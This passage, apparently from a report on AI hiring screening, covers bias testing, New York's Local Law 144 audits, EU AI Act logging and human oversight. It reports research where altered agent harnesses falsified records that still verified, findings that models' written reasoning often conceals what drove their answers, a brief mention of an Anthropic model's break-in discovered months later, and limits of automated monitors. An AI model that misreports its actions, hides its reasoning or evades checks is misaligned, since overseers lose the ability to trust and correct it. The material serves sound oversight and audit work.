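A supplier's new model may therefore undo a correction that the company made for the old one, or turn it into a bias the other way. The company should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Building the CVs by hand is slow, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a way to automate it. One language model lists the cues, and others write neutral CVs and then variants that each add a single cue without changing the qualifications. Someone still has to read a sample of the variants, because a model might also make a woman's CV slightly warmer in tone, and the test could not then separate the effect of tone from that of gender.

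### How well paired tests predict real treatment

A paired test gives strong evidence about whether a given cue changes what this model does with these CVs, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect will be among real applicants.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The screening company should therefore test with the employers' real job descriptions, its own instructions and the cutoffs that recruiters use.

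Names are not the only cue. A CV may also mention a women's football team, a school abroad or a language, and some of these details remain when an employer removes the name. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines how well open-weight models can still infer an applicant's ethnic background from such CVs, using five ethnic and cultural backgrounds in an Australian setting. Showing that a model can infer someone's background does not prove that the model uses it, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not measure discrimination in hiring as a whole.

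Some bias arises before the ranking, because many systems have a language model summarise each CV and then pass the summary to a recruiter or a second model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separates the facts in such summaries from the evaluative wording around them. Changing the name mainly affected the wording, and these small differences carried over into unstable hiring judgments. An average can miss this instability. If 20 pairs favour men and 20 favour women, the net gap is zero, but 40 people near the cutoff got a different result because of their names. The company should report both the net gap and the number of changed results. Paul and Nandy's checks of tone and hedging could help find the cause.

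The most important thing a paired test misses is any criterion that harms a group without referring to it. If the ranking marks down career breaks, changing the name on a CV doesn't affect its rank, because both versions have the same break. The test finds no difference, but women still rank lower on average because more of them have taken time off to raise children. Only results from real applicants reveal this, so the company also needs impact ratios.

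### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish such ratios. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

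For a tool that selects people, the audit reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, it instead reports the share of each group that scored above the median. This second measure can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 70 are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

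The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The notice must mention that applicants can request another process, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes as a right to "opt out". But *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) says the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative unless another law requires one, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

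The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most employers get their tools from vendors. The screening company would have no duty to arrange an audit, but its New York customers would need one and would expect its help. Employers may rely on data pooled from customers who use the same tool, provided they contribute some of their own. Gerchick and colleagues found several audits of one vendor's tools, published by different employers, that appeared to report the same results. An applicant can't tell from such an audit how that employer's use of the tool affects applicants.

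### How many employers comply

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures don't show that the rest broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and the employer itself decides whether it meets any of these conditions. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover. Of the 26 employers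 that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But the published audits are probably not typical. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fail the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so a lawyer may regard a fine for not publishing as the smaller risk.

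Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This figure is compatible with the earlier one, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. A few audits used invented data. In one kind, applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the tool.

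Missing data can change a result completely. If the tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x further applicants have no recorded group, Gerchick and colleagues bound the group's true selection rate by supposing that all x belong to it:

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

At the supermarket, 66 of 300 women got interviews. If another 100 applicants had not stated their sex and all were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 16.5% (66/400), if none of the 100 got interviews, to 41.5% (166/400), if all did. Against the men's 30%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.55 or as high as 1.38. In the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the same assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

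### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025, concluded that the enforcement was "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller got the advice to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their firm sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

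The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as data quality and auditor independence. This does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had published something, so the comparison does not cover the much larger number that had published nothing.

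The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to investigate all 17 fully. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors thought it had that power but rarely used it.

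The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division for complex investigations, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. New York employers that have relied on weak enforcement now face a larger risk and will probably ask their screening companies for better data.

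### Using sensitive data to find bias in the EU

To calculate an impact ratio by ethnic origin, the company has to know applicants' ethnic origin. EU data protection law forbids processing such data, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so the company can compare men with women under the ordinary rules.

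Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The European Union added it in the 2026 amendment to replace a narrower rule in Article 10, which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers can now use the exception too, as can providers of other systems and models. It already applies, so that providers can test before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

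The exception covers only processing that is strictly necessary, under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures restrict reuse of the data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties or lets them see it.
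- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

Because of the first condition, the company should begin with paired tests, which use invented CVs. It can then argue that it needs real data because these tests can't detect how career breaks or foreign qualifications affect real applicants. The fourth condition complicates outside audits. A New York-style auditor would want the individual records, but under Article 4a the company may have to calculate the ratios itself and hand over only totals. It is also unclear how an employer that holds the data could lawfully give it to the provider for testing.

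Deletion also makes later testing harder. If the company corrects a bias in March and replaces its language model in June, it needs new data to check whether the bias has returned. It should keep the totals and the test code, which contain no personal data.

Article 4a permits processing, but many European employers have never asked applicants about their ethnic origin, and applicants may reasonably hesitate to tell a company that is about to rank them. A voluntary form, stored where neither the ranking model nor the recruiters can access it, is probably the best method, though the people who fill it in may differ from those who don't. Guessing from names would introduce errors and probably wouldn't avoid the restrictions, because a guess about someone's ethnic origin is still data about it.

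Article 10 already requires providers of high-risk systems to test for bias, and the exception in Article 4a expressly leaves testing optional for everyone else. An employer that suspects the ranking is biased may therefore use sensitive data to investigate, but Article 4a doesn't require it to.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado had planned to go further than New York. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

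DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law also drops the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining requirements are mostly disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

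The law would very probably cover the screening system. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, it applies to technology whose output affects decisions about matters such as employment and is more than a trivial factor in them. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. After a rejection, it must describe in plain language what part the system played. Applicants can ask how to correct factual errors in their data, but they can't demand a correction of the score itself. A woman ranked low because of a career break could learn that the system influenced her rejection, but the explanation wouldn't show her whether the system treated other women the same way.

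Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law's start, though Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date in late November. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

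California's rules, which start on the same day, take a different approach. Zweifel-Keegan reports that businesses which let a system make significant decisions without human involvement must offer people an opt-out or an appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt if the business uses it only to assess whether someone can do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The screening system may fall outside the rules anyway, because recruiters approve its rejections. But an employer that wanted to automate those decisions and rely on the exemption would need evidence that the ranking doesn't discriminate, and would probably ask the screening company for its impact ratios and paired tests.

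## Recording what the system did

The screening company can calculate impact ratios only if it has kept records of who applied, how the system ranked them and what the recruiters did next. Many of these records are logs, which software writes automatically as events happen. Engineers also use logs to find faults, and the company may need them for an incident report or as evidence in court.

### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

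The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires the systems it covers to be able to record events. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after release and deployers' monitoring of it in use. The article doesn't specify any fields that a hiring tool's logs must contain.

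The EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a station with a watchlist). They must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally forbids a deployer to act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately, so the log has to identify both.

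Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

The screening company runs the system on its own servers, so it controls most of the logs. But an employer that copies the rankings into its own personnel software controls that copy and any record of what its staff do in that software. The contract should state which records each side keeps, since each may otherwise assume the other is keeping them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that deployers often wrongly expect the vendor's documents to cover their own processes.

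*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that an authority can demand access to a provider's logs under Article 21(2) if it gives reasons. It also points out that Article 12 requires an appropriate level of "traceability" but that the Act never defines the word. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), engineers each derive their own list of fields from the legal text.

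### Two draft standards

Two standards may eventually make logging less improvised. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to log an AI system's events, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that applies such logging to Article 12 of the Act. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international text supplies the technical foundation, and the European text adds the mapping to the Act that can create a presumption of compliance. A team that follows only ISO/IEC 24970 may get a sensible design but no such presumption.

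Neither standard was finished in autumn 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an ISO record showing that ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20, the last vote on a final draft, since 28 August. Public comment on the European draft closed on 20 August, and its catalogue entry lists a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the duties begin.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines traceability, which the Act leaves undefined. Under this definition, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log can meet that definition without showing why the system ranked a particular applicant 143rd.

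### Choosing events, identifiers and readers

AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, suggests starting from the risk register. For each measure against a risk, the team asks whether it will need evidence that an event occurred and, if so, designs a record of that event. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version of the international draft released for comment, also makes risk the main basis for deciding whether to log an event.

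For the screening system, that produces roughly these events:

- The system ranks an application or drafts an email.
- A check stops something, such as a CV with hidden text or an email that exceeds the daily cap.
- A recruiter opens an application, approves or rewrites an email, or overrules a rank.
- Someone changes the model, the instructions, a cutoff or a permission.
- Something that should have happened didn't, such as a reply to an applicant within 30 days.

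Teams easily forget to log an expected change that does not occur, because software normally writes an entry only when it does something. The European draft's definition of an event expressly includes such cases.

Log entries need identifiers that connect them. Every entry about an application needs the application's number, and every request to the language model needs its own number, which the company also passes to the email tool. Without the request number, nobody can tell which ranking led to which email. Each entry should also name the system's version, because a log that covers an update is hard to interpret if nobody knows which entries came before it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software that looks for compliance gaps, lists a missing link to the version as one of five ways logging falls short. The others are missing kinds of event, missing fields, retention that is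 too short, and manual or sampled recording. Its "mandatory" fields include an operator's identity and risk flags, which Article 12 does not specify for hiring tools, though the company would be wise to record both.

Different readers need different parts of the log. An engineer looking for a fault rarely needs names. An employer should see only entries about its own applicants. The agent should be able to add entries but never change or delete them. AESIA recommends also recording each access to the logs, with the reader's identity, permissions and location. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the international draft gives outsiders access only if they can keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

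The technical documentation must also explain how the system reacts when logging fails, for example because the storage is full. The safest design for the screening company is to write a log entry before and after sending each email, and to hold the email if the first entry can't be written. A crash between the two leaves the first entry unmatched, so an engineer knows where to look.

### One entry and a month's storage

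Suppose the system sends a rejection email in March 2028. The entry might contain the following, with each fingerprint shortened to a few characters.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 6 March 2028, 16:39:50 UTC |
| Case | Application 7719, vacancy 212, employer 17 |
| Versions | Screening system 4.2.1, instructions 31, the supplier's model of 15 January 2028 |
| Settings | Randomness 0, at most 800 words of output |
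| Documents retrieved | CV (fingerprint c81e…), job description version 3 (fingerprint 5d07…) |
| Output | Rank 143 of 250, with a pointer to the stated reasons |
| Tool calls | Read application: succeeded. Write rank: succeeded. Send email to the address on the application: succeeded |
| Checks | Figures match the employer's form, email 12 of 60 that day, approval found |
| Reviewer's action | Recruiter 08 opened the application at 15:36:20 and approved email text b7d0… unchanged at 15:39:48 |
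| Link | Fingerprint of the previous entry |

The record of who checked a result is the part of the log that companies most often leave incomplete. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool for language models, in about 32 person-hours. The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which person had checked the result. Adding the person's identity would have meant changing how users log in, and it also raised privacy concerns.

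The records take up little storage. If each of the month's 10,000 applications produces ten entries of about one kilobyte, the entries take up 100 megabytes. The full text of what the model received and wrote adds perhaps 50 kilobytes per application, or 500 megabytes. The tamper-protection system described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per entry, or 51 megabytes and five seconds of computing for 100,000 entries. The total is about 650 megabytes a month, or about four gigabytes for six months. The CVs take up more space, but the applications database already holds them.

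### How a hash chain works

A hash chain lets an employer that receives a log detect whether the screening company has edited it. The chain uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one.

1. The software writes entry 1 and calculates its fingerprint, h₁.
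2. It writes entry 2, adds h₁ to it, and calculates the fingerprint of the two together, h₂.
3. It continues in this way, so that for every entry eₙ

 hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, such as the employers.
5. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning and compares the results with those the outsiders hold.

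If someone changes entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every later fingerprint no longer match. Without step 4, the company could change entry 500, recalculate the fingerprints from there on and present a chain that looks intact. It could also cut off the most recent entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. Sending fingerprints every hour means the company can rewrite only the past hour's entries without being detected.

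Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, for about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. The 40 employers have contracts with the screening company, so a weekly or hourly email to each of them would be enough.

The chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the outsiders received a fingerprint, but not that the software recorded every event or recorded any of them accurately. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

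In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a hash chain over its own record and then altered its harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also mislead by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, though each record looked complete.

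### A record that someone else writes

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people to find the altered ones. One model caught 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. The people caught 37% of the altered records.

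Comparing the record with a separate ledger worked far better. The researchers kept this ledger outside the harness and recorded in it everything that passed between the harness and the model. In a test with rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. Few developers have such a ledger. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They relied on a language model to read the source code, but a model from a second company also found none.

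The screening company can check its log for missing entries more easily than most, because its system depends on other parties' computers. The language model's supplier counts every request, at least for billing, and an outside email provider records every message. If the log shows 10,000 rankings and the supplier billed for 10,400, someone should find out what the other 400 were, though they may be harmless retries.

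This comparison also matters for the company's promise that a recruiter approves every rejection. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lists three emails while the mail server lists four. No one can tell from the log who sent the fourth. Another email was confirmed in the agent's own chat window but has no matching approval on the separate server that issues approvals, so it breaks the firm's policy. Zhao concludes from such cases that a single unapproved email is enough to refute the promise, but confirming the promise requires an independent record in which every email would appear.

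The email tool's approval database can be one of these records, since the agent can't write to it. But the screening company runs that database, so an employer that wants to rely on the promise without trusting the company needs a copy of the approvals from its own recruiters' accounts, or at least the fingerprints.

### What even an accurate log leaves out

Even a complete and accurate log may not let anyone reproduce the system's output. The supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can cause tiny rounding differences that change a model's output even with the randomness set to zero. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time someone asks. The company therefore has to store the output, since it may not be able to regenerate it from the input. While the model is still available, the company can run the same application 20 times.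 If the rank stays between 135 and 150, 143 was a typical result. If the applicant reaches the top ten in three of the runs, chance played a large part in the rejection.

The model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models began to favour "A" on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic test, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their log, partly because recording it raises privacy concerns and may breach suppliers' contracts. The screening company should keep the short reasons that recruiters see, since those may have influenced the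 recruiters. But to find out whether a career break lowered a candidate's rank, it should rerun the CV with the break removed.

Logs also miss much of what happens between the system and the people who use it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that for high-risk work shared by people and machines, a log of inputs, outputs and errors does not satisfy Article 12. It proposes also recording, among other things, when authority passes between person and machine, the system's intended and actual roles, how people corrected misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. It illustrates the idea with an invented hiring process.

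Suppose a recruiter approves 60 rejections in four minutes. An ordinary log would contain 60 valid approvals and no errors. At four seconds per application, the system has in effect made the decisions it was formally only preparing for the recruiter. If the log also recorded when the recruiter opened each application, as the sample entry does, someone could at least notice this.

The paper's reading of the law goes rather far, because Article 12 leaves the provider to judge which events are relevant. Its advice is good up to a point, but no log shows whether the recruiter read what was on the screen, or whether a manager said in conversation to "just take the top ten". Timing every recruiter is also a form of workplace surveillance. In Germany, for example, an employer generally needs its works council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. The company could report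 times per team and open individual records only when someone disputes a decision.

### The duty to keep less

EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. A full log of the screening system contains CVs, rankings and recruiters' habits. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose such material to developers and auditors who don't need it, and still fail to show who authorised an action.

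The six-month minimum may not be long enough. Under the European draft, if a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A lost job is arguably irreversible, and an average employer needs nearly four months of data to detect a gap as large as the supermarket's. Six months therefore leaves little time to investigate, and a smaller employer may need a year. The company could keep the short entries for a year, delete the full texts after six months, and record its reasons.

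The company can also keep personal content out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain only short records that contain a fingerprint of the content, and store the encrypted content elsewhere. When the company deletes an applicant's CV, the fingerprint remains and the chain can still be verified, but nobody can later check what the CV said. The company should also mix a secret random value into each fingerprint and delete that value with the CV. Otherwise, someone with a list of likely email addresses could calculate their fingerprints and see which one matches.

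A court can override any such schedule. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they feared that deleted chats included evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. Under the order, it had to keep even deleted chats about illnesses, marriages and other matters unrelated to the lawsuit. The order exempted business customers with Enterprise contracts and software developers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

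A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep those it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The publishers could not prove what ChatGPT had written if OpenAI destroyed the only record, but the users had no say in a case that stopped OpenAI from deleting their data. The conflict was greater for European users. EU law lets a company refuse to delete data that it needs for legal claims. A company can also keep personal data to meet a "legal obligation", but an American court order does not count as one because the obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state.

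The screening company could face the same conflict on a smaller scale if a rejected applicant sues one employer. AESIA advises that nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings until their deletion is authorised. If the company stores each employer's logs separately and can suspend deletion for a single vacancy, it can preserve the 250 relevant applications and keep deleting the rest. If it can only suspend deletion for all its logs at once, it has to keep the data of every applicant to all 40 employers. Neither design gives complete protection, because a court can order the company to preserve more than it thinks reasonable, but storing less data in the first place limits the harm such an order can do.

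### Easy to enforce, easy to satisfy on paper

An authority can check the basic logging duty in an afternoon. It submits a test application, asks for the matching log entry, and then asks for an entry from five months ago. This takes much less expertise, and leaves much less to argue about, than deciding whether a system is as resilient as possible or whether a difference between groups amounts to discrimination. Logging also seems to require little work and storage, judging by the 32 person-hours and four gigabytes, so a provider can hardly argue that the duty is unreasonable.

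The same simplicity lets a company comply without making anyone safer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that keeping a log is a separate duty from human oversight under Article 14, so a company can store six months of flawless logs that nobody reads. Anthropic, for example, did not find its model's January break-in until August 2026, although it already had the records. Few companies that make hiring software would have searched their records.

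The Act requires providers to analyse how their products perform after release, and deployers to monitor them, but an authority will find it much harder to judge the quality of that work than to count log entries. Testing whether an outsider can use the log is better than checking that it exists. Once a month, the screening company could pick ten applications at random and ask someone who didn't build the system to work out from the log alone what happened to each and who decided it, then compare the answers with the mail provider's records and the recruiters' own accounts. If that person can't explain three of the ten, the company knows which fields to add. An employer or authority that asks for the results also learns more from them than from a certificate that the logs exist.

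## Letting people review and override decisions

A log may show that a recruiter approved 60 rejections in four minutes, but only after the emails have gone out. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to give the recruiter a real chance to disagree with the system before then.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do the following:

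- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output

Point (e) adds the stop button. All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

For point (a), the screening company might tell recruiters that the ranking is unreliable for foreign qualifications. For point (c), it might explain that the applicant ranked 143rd may be no worse than the one ranked 135th. Point (d) covers several powers, and *ComplianceAtlas* checks separately whether people can disregard, override and reverse an output in the time available. A recruiter disregards the ranking by reading applications in order of arrival, and overrides it by moving someone onto the shortlist.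 Reversing is the power designers most easily forget. A recruiter can reverse a rejection after the email has gone out by reopening the application and inviting the person, if the job is still open.

Article 14 allows both measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, employers must assign competent overseers and, as DLA Piper points out, give them the necessary support. AESIA's guide to human oversight (2025) leaves the deployer to decide how much the system may do on its own, while the provider builds the mechanisms for each level of autonomy.

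This division of duties works badly for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list suspected causes that include tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and screen design. The employer controls most of these, yet Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a matter of putting a notice in the manual, and they want authorities to require measures that make over-reliance less likely. That reading stretches the words "remain aware", but it fits the article's opening requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

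### Before, after or by sample

Paul and Nandy's three modes of oversight fit different parts of the screening system. A person needs to approve rejection emails before they are sent. AESIA generally recommends approval in advance for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions.

A person can review interview bookings soon after the system makes them, because they are easy to undo for a while. A recruiter who checks the day's bookings each evening can cancel a mistaken one before the applicant buys a train ticket. The review needs a deadline, because a booking can't be cancelled once the interview has taken place.

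Inspecting a sample is enough for emails that only confirm an application has arrived. Sampling can reveal that the system is going wrong, but it doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of patterns across many. The screening company needs both, since unfair treatment of a group shows up only across many outputs.

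Software often chooses which cases a person sees. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends sending decisions that look biased to human reviewers, but warns that a threshold that is too sensitive gives them too many cases to review, while one that is too lax misses harm. A threshold tuned on one dataset also worked poorly on another. At Anthropic, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't find out which harmful cases went unflagged, so some of the cases they read should be chosen at random from all cases.

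### How much reading this takes

If recruiters spend three minutes on each of the month's 10,000 applications, the reading takes 500 hours, which is full-time work for about three people. Split among the 40 employers, that is 12.5 hours each. Most could find the time, but they bought the system to avoid this reading. If they treat approval as a formality and spend four seconds on each application, the work takes about 11 hours. An instruction manual doesn't remove the temptation to do this, because it saves the employers almost 490 hours a month in total.

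Recruiters could spend three minutes on each of the 2,000 applications nearest the cutoff, which would take 100 hours, and 30 seconds on each of the rest, which would take another 67. But a system that marks people down for career breaks may rank good applicants far below the cutoff, where recruiters would spend the least time. The company should therefore also ask recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications carefully.

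The rule of three also gives the approximate size of the random sample needed to find a fault. If 5% of decisions are faulty, reviewers need to check about 3/0.05, or 60, to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision. The exact number is 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), and checking that many takes about three hours. If reviewers recognise only half the faults they see, they need 119 checks for the same chance of noticing one.

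The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for a million applications as for 10,000, so rules that demand a fixed percentage can mislead. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published in 2026 for the EU institutions it oversees, gives 10% as an example. For all 10,000 applications in the screening system, that means 1,000 checks, far more than are needed to notice that 5% of decisions are faulty. For one employer with 250 applications, it means 25 checks, which at the same error rate would miss every faulty decision more than a quarter of the time.

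The same point counts against Paul and Nandy's conclusion that 50 checks a day were far too few to detect a 5% drop in the quality of the advice chatbot's answers. The checks covered 0.4% of the answers, but that share is irrelevant. If 5% of the answers were faulty, 50 random checks would include at least one of them on 92% of days.

Noticing that quality has dropped is harder than finding one fault, because even a good system makes some mistakes. To distinguish a new fault rate p₁ from the usual rate p₀, a team needs roughly

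n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 150 checks, or three days at 50 a day. The share of the chatbot's answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, which takes about 170 checks to detect, or less than four days once the higher rate has set in. Paul and Nandy's verdict is right if the company had to notice the change on the same day. If a week was soon enough, 50 checks a day would probably have been adequate, provided that staff picked the answers at random, recognised made-up content and added up their results. The rise went on for six weeks, so at least one of those conditions probably wasn't met.

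### How well people correct machines

Reviewers can only correct faults that they recognise. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with people who hire and lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe an experiment in three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. To stand in for a job, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. To stand in for a loan, they received 100 units of play money, which the experiment tripled, and decided how much to pay back.
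2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. The AI graded each applicant, and the researchers told participants whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

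The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their choices were no better than random, and having an AI did not improve them.

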